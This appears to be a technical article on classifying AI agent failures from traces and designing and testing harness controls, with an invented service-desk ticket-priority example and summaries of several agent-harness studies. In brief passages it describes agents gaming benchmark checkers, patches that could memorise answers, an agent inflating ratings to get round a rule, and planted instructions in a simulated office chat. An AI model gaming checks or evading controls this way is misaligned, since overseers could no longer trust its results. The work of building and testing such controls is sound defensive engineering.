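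*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 traces of incident diagnosis in ITBench. In the table, recall is the share of true causes that the agent named. The two rows on wrong checks come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which covers the same three models.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
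| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Checked wrongly, failed traces | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Checked wrongly, successful traces | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini typically found the right signals but stopped before confirming its conclusion. In 92% of its failed traces, Kimi identified the correct next step and then did something else. In about a quarter of those traces it left the task, for example to debug its own scripts after a minor tool error. GPT-OSS-120B accumulated errors and sometimes lost track of the alerts it was investigating. A control that requires evidence before the agent finishes might help Gemini most, while Kimi may need firmer rules about when to stop.

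Sebin and colleagues call wrong checking the strongest predictor of failure, but they list it among the errors from which an agent can recover. Differences between models help explain how it can be both. Wrong checking was 4.7 times as common in Gemini's failed traces as in its successful ones, but only about 1.9 times as common for the other two models, which often succeeded despite it. Part of the association with failure follows from how the label is defined, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has necessarily checked wrongly. Sebin and colleagues don't report how well the labels matched human judgement on these traces, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

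Their comparison with successful runs is worth copying because it shows that repeated steps are not necessarily a fault. Repeated steps appeared in more than 90% of Kimi's successful runs, and in 71% of Gemini's successful runs compared with 59% of its failed ones. An engineer who has restarted a service needs to check it more than once, so a control that blocked all repetition could have made these agents worse.

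### Classifying 900 traces by hand

Roig started without a list of failure classes. The study covers three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, on ten kinds of task involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases. It uses 30 randomly chosen runs for each combination of model and task, or 900 traces in total. Roig analysed them entirely by hand, noting behaviour that recurred and then checking whether patterns found in one model also appeared in the traces already read from other models.

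Agents failed in four ways across models and tasks. They acted without first checking the information they needed, for example by guessing a database's column names. When something was missing, they substituted a plausible alternative, so a service desk agent could reset the password of another user with the same first name. Irrelevant data misled them. On demanding tasks, they produced malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops.

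Some of these patterns would be hard to find with MAST. For instance, none of its modes specifically covers irrelevant data, so a judge would have to classify such a run as drifting off the task or wrong checking. Reading runs without fixed categories can reveal patterns particular to an environment, but it takes much longer and the results depend more on the reader. These models ran without extended reasoning, and Roig limited them to one tool call per turn, so the patterns may be less common in agents with other settings.

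A company's own list of failure classes can probably stay short. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system tend to be limited in variety and to recur. It also warns that labelled failure data are often specific to one field. A sensible procedure is to read 50 to 100 traces by hand, borrow the MAST modes that fit and add classes for the failures they don't cover.

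### Self-Harness

*Self-Harness* automates the whole path from failed traces to a changed harness, using the same model throughout. In each round, the agent attempts a set of held-in tasks, whose traces it may later study. For each failed run $r_i$, the system writes a signature with three parts:

$$\phi(r_i)=(c_i,q_i,m_i)$$

The cause $c_i$ is the reason the checker rejected the run, such as a missing file. The status $q_i$ describes how the agent's behaviour contributed to that result, and the mechanism $m_i$ describes the behaviour in general terms. The mechanism matters because the same cause can require different repairs. In one trace, MiniMax M2.5 explored a dataset at length and stopped without writing the answer file. In another, Qwen3.5 wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, then deleted it. Both runs ended with a missing file, but a reminder to write the file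 early would have helped only MiniMax.

The system puts two failures in the same group only if all three parts match exactly. It ranks the groups by the number of failures in each and by an estimate of how likely a harness change is to help. The model then receives the top groups, examples of behaviour to preserve, a summary of earlier attempts and a list of the parts of the harness it may edit. The model proposes several different small edits and records the targeted failure, the expected effect and what might get worse for each. It should skip groups that seem to reflect a limit of the model or the difficulty of one task.

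Each edit then goes through a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken what already worked. The test covers the held-in tasks and a second set whose traces the model never sees. With $\Delta$ for the change in the number of passes, the system accepts an edit if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}}\ge0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{out}}\ge0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{out}})>0 .$$

It merges the accepted edits and starts the next round. The researchers tested this with three models on three benchmarks: 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 180 AppWorld tasks. Each model attempted every task twice. The table gives pass rates on the second set, before and after.

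| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine pairs improved on both sets. But the system used the second set to decide which edits to keep, so it isn't an independent test. Under the acceptance rule, the recorded score on that set can't fall from one accepted edit to the next, and some edits will pass by luck. If an edit has no real effect and luck on the two sets is independent, it has at least an even chance of doing no worse on each, so it passes roughly a quarter of the time. The smallest gain in the table, GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, is one more success in 66 attempts. The larger gains are harder to explain by luck, but measuring them properly would take a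 third set of tasks that wasn't used to select edits.

Part of the largest overall gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% for GLM-5 on AppWorld, may come from satisfying AppWorld's checker rather than from better work. One retained edit was an instruction to read every page of a list before changing records, which would be useful in any office. Another was to leave the answer field empty when a task asked for an action instead of information, but a customer would be unlikely to object to an extra sentence there. The researchers acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect patterns specific to a benchmark.

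### Exact signatures or looser similarity

Exact matching makes it easy to see why two failures are grouped together, and it separates failures that look alike but need different repairs. But it also separates failures of the same kind when their labels differ. One trace may get the mechanism "never saved the report" and another "omitted the required output", although the agent did the same thing in both. Even with a fixed vocabulary, labeling errors can split a class. If each of a signature's three parts is correct 90% of the time, independently, the whole signature is correct in $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of cases. A class with 20 failures would then appear as one group of about 15, with the other five scattered, and a class with only three failures might disappear from the ranking.

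The looser method uses a text-embedding model to turn each trace into a list of numbers, then groups traces whose numbers are close. It tolerates differences in wording, but it may group traces by subject rather than by cause of failure. For example, it could group two failed refunds even though one agent skipped the identity check and the other relied on an incomplete search. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* argues that existing embedding models don't adequately capture the structure of an agent's reasoning.

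Developers can combine the two methods by defining a fixed vocabulary for each part of the signature, grouping failures by exact match, and using similarity only to suggest groups that a person might merge. If it is still unclear whether two groups share a mechanism, developers can test this in the sibling environments that ProbeAgent builds.

### What a usable class contains

Whoever writes a control needs more than a name like "labelling errors". For the wrong label in the Windows Server case, an entry might look like this, with invented figures:

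| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The agent attaches an article found by an automated search in the same run, labels it "resolution" or "applied", and nothing in the trace shows that the article solved the problem |
| Examples | Five traces, each with its first wrong step and evidence of the origin |
| Near misses | The customer confirmed that the article worked before the agent chose "resolution"; the agent chose the right label but the wrong article |
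| Frequency | 14 of the 60 ordinary runs in which the agent attached a searched article |
| Severity | Staff can correct the label, but other customers may receive the unproven article in the meantime |

To test the description, two people who didn't write it can apply it to new traces, including successful ones, and measure their agreement with kappa. Low agreement usually means the boundary is unclear. Near misses help clarify it and later become cases in which the control should do nothing.

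A failure's frequency should be its share of the runs in which it could have occurred. Fourteen failures in 400 runs is 3.5%, but if the failure was possible in only 60 of those runs, the frequency is 23%. The higher figure is a better guide to what will happen if customers send more requests that can trigger the failure. The runs also have to come from the ordinary set of cases, not the hard one.

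Severity needs its own entry because frequency doesn't measure it. *Self-Harness* ranks groups by support and by the chance of a useful repair, which suits benchmarks where every failure counts equally. On a service desk, the same ranking would put 14 wrong labels above one email that sent a customer's records to another company. One such email is enough to justify a class, even if developers can't yet estimate how often it would happen.

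## Turning a failure class into candidate control logic

A failure class describes what went wrong but not how to prevent it. Developers may only need to explain a tool better, or they may have to take it away from the agent. More restrictive changes depend less on the model following instructions, but they also tend to block more correct work.

### An invented example: ticket priority

The service desk in this example is invented, along with its policy, tickets and figures. The policy rates each ticket's impact (how many people the problem affects) and urgency (how soon it will do harm) from 1 for high to 3 for low. Priority $p$ must follow from impact $i$ and urgency $u$:

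$$p=i+u-1$$

Priorities therefore run from 1 to 5. The ticket software doesn't enforce the formula and saves any priority it receives. When it saves a priority of 1, it pages the on-call engineer.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens ticket 4471 | One printer is down. Impact 3, urgency 2, priority 4. The employee writes that her manager is furious and wants this treated as top priority. |
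| 2 | Opens the priority policy | The full policy, including the formula |
| 3 | Updates the ticket with priority 1 | Success |
| 4 | Tells the employee that her ticket now has top priority | Message sent |

The ticket should have stayed at priority 4. Every call succeeded, so a checker has to recalculate the priority from the saved ratings to catch the error. The agent first went wrong at step 3, when it already had the formula in view. This suggests that the model caused the error, but a change to the harness may still prevent the failure.

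The class description could read: "The agent saves a priority that differs from the one the formula gives for the ticket's saved impact and urgency, and nobody has approved an exception." It leaves out printers and angry managers because the same failure could happen with a broken laptop and a polite customer. Developers found this failure in 11 of the 46 ordinary runs in which the agent changed a priority. A good control lets two near misses through. In one, the agent raises the impact to 1 because an outage has spread to the whole office, then saves the matching priority. In the other, it saves an exception that the incident manager has approved.

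### Nine forms of change

| Form | Can prevent | Can't prevent | Correct work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated convention | Failures from not knowing a rule | Breaking a rule the agent has read | None directly |
| Clearer tool definition | Misread fields and impossible values | A valid value that is wrong in this case | Little, unless it removes an option somebody needs |
| Corrected arguments | Slips with only one sensible repair | A wrong intention | None if the repair is right; otherwise it silently alters correct calls |
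| Deterministic calculator | Errors in arithmetic and dates | Wrong inputs, or an agent that doesn't use it | None |
| Required order of steps | Skipped and premature steps | A step done badly | Cases that need a different order |
| Precondition check | Forbidden calls, if the harness has the relevant facts | Omissions, and breaches that depend on unrecorded facts | Exceptions that the rule leaves out |
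| Stop rule | Endless loops and finishing too early | Damage done before the stop | Long attempts that would have succeeded |
| Human approval | Errors of judgement that a person can spot | Errors the approver misses | None permanently, but correct requests wait too |
| Removed permission | All misuse of that tool | The same harm through another tool | Every legitimate use |

The order is approximate. For example, a calculator that the agent can ignore is weaker than a correction that runs on every call. The first two forms usually change only what the model reads, so they are harness changes but not controls.

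In the ticket failure, the agent had just read the formula and ignored it, so the easiest fix, adding another sentence to the prompt, may not work. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between delivering a policy to the agent, the agent following it, and code enforcing it. In one of its scenarios, a customer asks for a refund, and the policy requires the agent to offer a credit once before paying. The agents retrieved the policy in every trial, but without a guard enforcing that order, they could still go straight to the payment.

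*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of repairing the harnesses for four benchmarks, one using every kind of change and the other using only prompt edits. On AppWorld, prompt edits raised the success rate from 36.7% to 37.4%, while the full repair raised it to 43.0%. Across the four benchmarks, prompt edits achieved between 11% and 40% of the full repair's gain. They helped most on GAIA, a set of research questions.

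A clearer tool definition shows the agent the rule when it chooses an action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a feature called Tool Guide that adds such guidance to a tool's description for the current session. Developers can also restrict the values a field accepts so that the software rejects any others. That wouldn't help with the printer ticket, because 1 is a valid priority for some tickets.

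If the agent updates the ratings but omits the priority, the harness can calculate it and add it to the call. Silently replacing a 1 with a 4 is riskier because the agent would still tell the employee that it had saved a 1, even though the record would be correct. With a separate calculator tool, the agent can receive a 4 and still save a 1.

A required order could make the agent assess impact and urgency before it changes the priority. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that a guard on a single action responds only when the agent proposes that action. A harness that tracks the agent's place in the workflow can supply missing steps earlier. *STAGE* (2026) describes a stricter design in which an ordinary program runs the whole procedure. The program gives the model one limited task at a time, checks the result and selects the next step. Neither design would necessarily prevent the ticket failure,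 because the ticket already had correct ratings and the agent could have followed every step and still chosen the wrong number.

A precondition check can compare the number with the ratings because both are in the call or the records. Other rules depend on the conversation. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard without access to the conversation can't check whether the customer agreed to a change, and a list of keywords fails when the customer agrees in unexpected words. *PolicyGuard* instead has a language model read the whole conversation before each call that changes a record. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that their own version of this method made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. Their alternative is a program that checks calls against facts taken only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't pass the check by claiming that the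 customer has approved.

Stop rules can end a run or prevent the agent from ending it too soon. In one AppWorld run that Chen and colleagues analysed, the agent requested a payment but left out a required email address. The harness caught the error but reported success and let the agent declare the task complete. The repair shows the error to the agent and accepts completion only if the expected payment request exists. On the invented desk, a similar rule could prevent the agent from closing a ticket with the wrong priority, but the on-call engineer would already have received the page. A limit on repeated steps could also end runs that would have succeeded, since many successful incident diagnoses in ITBench contained such steps.

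*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes a human-approval feature that scans the agent's code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses until someone approves them. The head of the service desk could approve every priority 1 assignment this way. That would probably have caught the printer case, but a real outage at night would also have to wait for approval.

Finally, developers could remove the agent's permission to write the priority. The agent could then no longer save a wrong number directly, but it also couldn't record an approved exception. It might try to satisfy the employee another way, such as by raising the impact.

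### A control for the ticket example

This candidate combines a corrected argument with a precondition check:

```
before update_ticket(ticket, changes):
    if changes contains no impact, urgency or priority:
        allow
    new = saved ticket with changes applied
    if ticket has an approved exception:
        expected = priority in the exception
    else if new.impact or new.urgency is empty:
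        reject: "Set impact and urgency first."
    else:
        expected = new.impact + new.urgency - 1
    if changes contains no priority:
        changes.priority = expected
    else if changes.priority is not expected:
        reject and return the message below
    allow
```

The incident manager records exceptions with a tool that the agent doesn't have. If a rating is missing, the control rejects the call. Yu and colleagues recommend this for confirmations and permissions. When the relevant fact is missing, a rule that forbids an action under some condition will let the action through, while a rule that requires a condition will block it.

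For the printer ticket, the agent would receive this message:

> This change was not saved. Ticket 4471 has impact 3 and urgency 2, so its priority must be 4 (Priority Policy, section 2). If new evidence shows that a rating is wrong, correct it and note the evidence. Otherwise, leave the priority at 4 and explain this to the employee. Only the incident manager can approve an exception.

A bare "error" might lead the agent to repeat the call or tell the employee that the system is down. The message gives the values, the rule and the permitted next steps, but it also reveals how to get around the rule.

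That is the first failure the control does not catch. If the agent gives the printer an impact of 1 and an urgency of 1, the formula produces a priority of 1. The control only checks that the numbers agree, and deciding whether one printer deserves a high impact takes judgement. Requiring approval for large increases in impact might catch some of these cases.

The second is an omission. Suppose the employee writes an hour later that nobody in the building can print, and the agent replies kindly but never calls `update_ticket`, so the control never runs. A stop rule could require the agent to review the ratings after each new message from the employee, though this would add a step on tickets where nothing has changed.

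A simpler candidate is to remove the priority field from the agent's tool and have the harness fill it in every time. The agent would then have no rejected calls to retry or messages to misread. But the check lets developers count rejected calls and see how often the agent still tries to break the rule, so both versions are worth testing.

### When a control blocks the wrong calls

A language model can draft rules from all the clauses of a service desk policy, which may number in the dozens, but some of those rules may not work. Yu and colleagues, at the firm Corners, studied such failures using the customer-service policies of an airline and a retailer from a successor to tau-bench. People prepared a fixed list of conditions that code can check, and a model matched each clause of the policy to conditions and tools. Five attempts produced 79 candidate rules for the airline, of which 29 (37%)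 could not work as written. For the retailer, 7 of 53 (13%) could not.

One retail rule required authentication before any action. This blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have continued. Other rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent looked something up, or relied on an argument that the tool didn't have. The researchers' program found these faults without using a model, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It doesn't find every deadlock, because two rules that each work alone can block each other's steps.

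The ticket control has a milder version of the authentication fault. If a new ticket has neither an impact nor an urgency rating and an agent sets them in separate calls, the control rejects both calls. It should allow a call that only fills in a missing rating.

Some rules run but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old runs that had passed their tests, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so the right repair was to remove it from the payment request tool and keep it on the other.

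With the repaired rules in force, the share of record changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The researchers measured this with a separate set of rules they had written by hand. The agent made only 116 changes, down from 353, yet the share of tasks it passed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although this increase could be chance. For the retailer, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and the pass rate was about two points lower. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. A missing rule blocks nothing and causes no errors, so developers need an independent check to notice it.

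A rule can also block much more legitimate work. In a simulated office chat where attackers had planted instructions, the researchers replaced a rule that never took effect with one that refused any recipient the user hadn't named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none. But the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks, down from 57.1% to 14.3%, because ordinary office work often involves writing to people whose names the agent finds by reading.

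### AutoHarness and the advantage of complete rules

A model can write a check for forbidden actions without a policy document if the environment reliably rejects those actions. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tried this with text versions of games such as chess, checkers and blackjack. The motivation was that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chess competition between language models.

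Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two short functions for each game, `propose_action()` to suggest a move and `is_legal_action()` to check whether it was legal. A program then played ten copies of the game in parallel, stopping when a move was illegal or the code crashed. The model received up to five of the failed steps with their error messages and revised the code. A search procedure chose which version to revise next, balancing versions that already worked well against less explored ones. The process took an average of 14.5 rounds per game.

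The finished functions can work in three ways. As a filter, the code generates legal moves and the model ranks them. As a verifier, the code checks the model's move and, if it is illegal, prompts the model again with a warning. In the third version, the code plays without a model. Lou and colleagues mainly tested the verifier. With it, the model made no illegal moves in any of the 145 games, in test runs of 1,000 steps from ten different starting points. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its verifier won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%.

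The result depends on complete rules that software enforces, which a company seldom has. A game's software rejects every illegal move immediately, so the model can practise without limit and always learn which moves were wrong. The invented ticket software, by contrast, reports success when the agent saves the wrong priority. Company policies also leave things out, contradict one another and depend on what a customer meant. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games in which players communicate in free text, and those games most resemble a service desk. In a simulated enterprise, the builder's checker can replace the game's rules, but any control that a model learns from it will reproduce the checker's mistakes.

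The score of 100% also reflects only whether illegal moves got through, so a verifier could achieve it while rejecting many legal moves. Such rejections matter less in a game, where the player can usually choose another move, than at a service desk, where the rejected action may be the only correct one.

### Vestrum: placing a control where the failure arises

Developers could catch a wrong priority when the agent saves it or in a review of the finished ticket. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that attaches each change to the part of the harness where the error began. A language model reads the failed trace, finds where the error started and describes the error in a form that the model can recognise in other traces. The program improves existing harnesses, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, without access to their source code.

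In one class of failure, an agent repairing software changes a file before working out which property of the software must stay the same. The response was an "edit gate", which requires the agent to write down that property and a small test for it before its first change to an existing file. The gate applies only to repair tasks, a restriction that can affect whether a candidate is accepted. Another candidate added reference notes to every task and was rejected because performance on a different kind of task got worse. It was accepted when the notes appeared only on repair tasks.

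The search also included reviews of finished answers, which spoiled more answers than they fixed. On AMA-Bench, a benchmark of questions about an agent's past work, a reviewer rewrote 82 of 120 answers, fixing 5 and spoiling 9. On LoCoMo, which covers long conversations, a reviewer changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. By contrast, another check compared each note with its source when the agent saved it, and repaired 17 of the 18 AMA-Bench notes it examined.

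Either of the first two results could be due to chance, since 9 against 5 and 6 against 2 are small differences. The final tests give stronger support for early checks. Switching them off lowered the score on LoCoMo from 75.1% to 73.2%, and on part of UltraHorizon, a benchmark in which agents work out hidden rules, from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100. The edit gate has no measured benefit. In development, another instruction had already led the agent to write down the property and the test.

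Another reason to check the invented ticket early is that a review of the finished ticket could restore priority 4 but couldn't undo the page to the engineer.

Parashar and colleagues had only one to ten long runs to learn from in each setting, so a proposed change could easily have contained answers copied from those runs. Before trying a change, they checked it for copying with a second model and a search for telltale names and numbers. In a cell classification task, the model rejected 5 of 19 proposals. A ticket control that mentions the number 4471 or treats printers as a special case should fail the same check.

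With all its accepted changes, Claude Code passed 70.3% of the individual checks on eight difficult, previously unseen programming tasks, up from 63.7%, at almost the same cost. Neither version passed every check on any task, so the improvement was in partly finished work. Each setting had only one search, and another might have found different changes.

### StarHarness: searching for changes to a whole harness

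The automated search by Esakkiraja and colleagues most resembles the work of a company's developers, because it ran in three simulated workplaces: incident diagnosis in ITBench, IT service management in EnterpriseOps-Gym and finance in AutomationBench. The agent's model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed while a second copy of GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the prompts, tools, tool arguments, order of work and rules for finishing.

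The researchers first ran the agent with its original harness and recorded how it failed on each task, for example by choosing the wrong tool, losing information or drawing a conclusion too early. They used these failure modes, the scores and the share of checks passed to choose a varied pool of typically about half the tasks, and held out the rest for the final measurement. Where the procedure used selection cases, they split the pool into search and selection cases, with a similar mix of failures in each. The proposing model could read the traces and results of the search cases, but not the content or individual results of the selection cases.

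In each round, the model wrote one patch. A program checked which files it changed and whether the agent could still run a task. The model then named one failed task that the agent should pass with the patch. If the agent still failed that task, the program rejected the patch without running a full test. Otherwise, it ran the selection cases and kept the patch only if the average score rose, or if the score stayed the same and the agent passed more individual checks. Later rounds used a log of accepted and rejected patches.

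Patches were not allowed to contain answers, treat a task differently because of its ID, copy the checker's conditions into the prompt or read hidden data. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the score on the search cases would have been to memorise them.

The search accepted 21 patches:

| | ITBench | EnterpriseOps-Gym | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 103 | 100 |
| Accepted patches | 4 | 12 | 5 |
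| Score on all tasks | 40.0% → 75.0% | 23.3% → 43.7% | 57.1% → 83.2% |
| Gain on the tasks used in the search | 45.0 points | 22.0 points | 23.0 points |
| Gain on held-out tasks | 31.7 points | 15.1 points | 29.3 points |
| Change in cost per task | −17% | −53% | −29% |

The held-out gains are the best guide to how the agent would do on new tasks from the same environments. In the first two columns, they are about a third smaller than the gains on the tasks used in the search, so some of the improvement was probably specific to those tasks. The task sets are also small. If half of the 103 service tasks were held out, a 15.1-point gain would be about eight more successes.

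Many of the patches were simple. The server in EnterpriseOps-Gym rejects calls that contain certain empty values, so one repair removed empty and placeholder values before each call. Another made the agent update a ticket's priority together with its impact and urgency, much as in the invented example. For finance tasks, the harness gained calculators for dates and amounts, and the agent had to work out what a task required before changing any records. In ITBench, a new overview ranked the likely causes of an incident. The agent did worse on some incidents with the new harness than with the original, because it kept searching for deeper causes when it should have stopped at the immediate one.

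The number of finance tasks with rule violations fell from 20 to 4, which explains part of the higher score because any violation reduced a task's score to zero. The agent also did more of the required work. Its average partial credit, which the researchers report separately, rose from 67.3% to 86.1%.

Esakkiraja and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of individual patches. Some of the 21 may have contributed nothing, or done harm that the others outweighed. A company that copied only the priority rule would therefore have no evidence of its effect alone. The search also started from a modest harness. OpenAI's Codex, with its own harness and none of these patches, scored 41.7% on the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, only two points below the result of the search. Much of the gain there may therefore have come from repairs that a well-developed general harness already includes. Researchers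 also dispute whether such searches beat giving an unchanged agent more attempts.

Without further changes, the finished harnesses also raised scores for other models, by 10.7 to 46.3 points in all nine combinations of benchmark and additional model. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *HarnessForge* that such gains aren't guaranteed, because a more elaborate harness can fail if the model can't reliably follow its procedures. The smallest gain came from GPT-5.5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where it had the highest starting score of the four models tested.

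All of these tests ran in the same three simulated environments. The patches carried over to other simulated tasks and other models, but nobody tested them at a live company. The repair that removes empty values illustrates the risk. It suits a server that rejects such values, but in another company's ticket system, sending an empty value might be the normal way to unassign a ticket from someone who has left the company. The patch would then discard a correct instruction and leave the ticket assigned to that person.

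## Testing a candidate before accepting it

The control for ticket priorities might work on one ticket and fail on the next, or it might also block correct updates. Developers can test for these faults with six groups of cases, starting with the group that takes the least effort to run. They can then reject bad candidates early and reserve the held-out cases for promising candidates.

| Cases | Example for the ticket control | What a good result suggests | What a bad result suggests |
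|---|---|---|---|
| The original failure | Ticket 4471, the broken printer | The control can prevent this failure | It has a bug or never runs |
| Other members of the class | A broken laptop and a polite employee | It deals with the mechanism | It fits only the first ticket |
| Cases that used to pass | Ordinary updates, replies and closures | Existing work survives | It blocks or confuses the agent |
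| Harmless lookalikes | An outage that justifies priority 1 | The rule has the right boundary | The rule is too broad |
| Held-out cases | Tickets the author has never seen | New tickets in the same simulation also benefit | The gain came from memorised details or luck |
| Other models | The same tickets with next year's model | The control fits the software and the policy | It makes up for one model's habits |

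If the unchanged agent saves the wrong priority in 60% of its runs on ticket 4471, a useless control will seem to work in 40% of single reruns. The chance that it will seem to work in ten reruns in a row is about 0.01%. Developers should also check the trace for the rejected call, because the agent may have chosen the right priority by itself.

The other cases in the class should share the mechanism and differ in everything else. For example, the agent might change the urgency first and the priority in a later call. If the control works on ticket 4471 but fails on these cases, it is probably too specific to that ticket.

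It matters whether an agent can still complete the tasks it completed before a change, because a higher total can hide new failures. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model revises the harness of another. In a simulated household, an agent had to cool a mug but cooled a cup instead, so the revising model added a check that rejected actions on the wrong type of object. The agent completed 98 of 120 tasks with the candidate harness, up from 85 with a minimal one. But it failed 17 tasks that it had completed with the minimal harness, so it must have completed 30 that it had failed before. Successes on tasks involving two objects fell from 17 to seven.

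The revising model then read the 17 failures. In 16, the first mistake was an action the harness could have flagged as premature, such as picking up a second object while still holding one. With checks for these situations, the agent completed 118 of the 120 tasks, although by then the revising model had studied those tasks closely.

Some apparent breakages happen by chance. If an agent passes each of 100 cases 90% of the time, it will fail about ten of them in the next run even if nobody changes anything. Developers therefore need to rerun the old harness alongside the new one.

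An earlier version of the household check also failed on a harmless lookalike. In some tasks the agent has to use a lamp to examine an object, but the check stopped it from picking up the lamp because a lamp was the wrong type of object. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a similar fault in the author's own desktop harness. A change that hid files containing passwords passed a security review that measured only what the change blocked. Afterwards, agents in some projects couldn't read settings files they needed for ordinary work.

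Joshi proposes running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change and comparing the permission layer's decisions with its earlier ones. For the ticket control, developers could replay stored update calls through both versions and read every call where the decisions differ.

The tests may miss a fault. Joshi checks this by planting small mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as changing a retry limit from four to three, and confirming that a test fails. In the ticket control, a developer could change the formula from $i+u-1$ to $i+u$. If every test still passes, none of them checks the priority.

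Testing a harness change with other models is worthwhile because a company will probably replace its model before it replaces its ticket software, and a change that helps one model can hurt another. In ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed loop in which the agent reasons before each action raised the average score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 36.2 to 54.8 but lowered that of Qwen3.5-27B from 23.1 to 11.0. Joshi recommends listing the parts of a harness that compensate for a weak model whenever the model changes, then measuring whether each one still helps. A stronger model may still need a check that enforces company policy, but a reminder to finish the task may only hinder it.

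### Writing the conditions before the test

The system that Wang and colleagues built requires the revising model to write down its acceptance conditions before each validation run, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss failures after a test. The target tasks must improve by a stated amount, named tasks that currently succeed must still succeed, and the traces must show that the change took effect. The model may accept the candidate only if all the conditions hold.

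One of their ScienceWorld examples shows why the last condition is useful. The agent had to select the animal with the shortest or longest life, and a wrong choice ended the task with a score of −100. The revising model first added notes on life spans. Scores on two target tasks rose from −100 to 100, but the score on a task the agent had previously completed fell to −100 because it chose a frog egg over a baby mouse. The agent later failed that task again, even with that exact comparison in the notes.

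The next candidate ranked the animals, gave the agent the ranking, and included a rule to block a wrong selection. All six life-span tasks scored 100, but the agent chose correctly each time after seeing the ranking, so the blocking rule never ran. The written plan required at least one of two new blocking rules to run, and neither did. Two protected tasks of other kinds also failed, so the model did not accept the candidate.

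The model later tested the same candidate, unchanged, on 52 new variants under a new plan and accepted it. Testing on new cases is a sensible way to settle an unclear result, but the two earlier failures still needed an explanation. Repeated attempts also weaken the test, because a useless candidate with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three tests. The life-span rule still hadn't blocked anything when the model accepted the whole candidate.

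The same model wrote the conditions and judged the results, and no researcher reviewed its decisions. A company can do better by having someone other than the control's author approve the plan and read the results. For the ticket control, the plan might require the right priority in nine of ten runs of ticket 4471 and in 18 of 20 other cases from the class. It might also require that no approved exception be rejected and no new forbidden action occur.

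Wang and colleagues also gave their instructions for diagnosis and validation to another program that searches for harness changes. The resulting harnesses scored an average of 21.6 points higher on ScienceWorld than those found without the instructions, and each of the three searches with the instructions did better than all three without them. The instructions also changed how the model diagnosed failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing the conditions first.

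### Repairs, breakages and chance

Suppose the ticket control applies to 200 held-out cases, and developers run each case once with the old harness and once with the new one. With the new harness, 24 cases that had failed succeed, and 9 that had succeeded fail. The other 167 have the same result with both. The net gain of 15 successes raises the success rate by 7.5 percentage points.

A sign test shows how surprising this would be if the control had no effect. It ignores the 167 unchanged cases and treats each of the other 33 as a coin toss between a repair and a breakage. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 9, in either direction, is

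$$p=2\sum_{k=24}^{33}\binom{33}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{33}\approx0.0135 .$$

A useless control would produce such a split about once in 74 tests. This is fairly good evidence of a real effect if developers tested only this control. It is weaker if they tested ten candidates on the same 200 cases and kept the best, because each candidate had its own chance of a lucky result. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates:

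$$10\times0.0135=0.135 .$$

That is no longer strong evidence. The correction gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one of ten useless candidates would do this well. If their results were independent, the chance itself would be about 0.127.

The correction changes the p-value but not the estimated gain, which is also too high because choosing the highest score tends to select for luck as well as good controls. If ten useless candidates each changed the result of 33 cases at random, the best of them would, on average, seem to gain about nine cases, or 4.4 percentage points.

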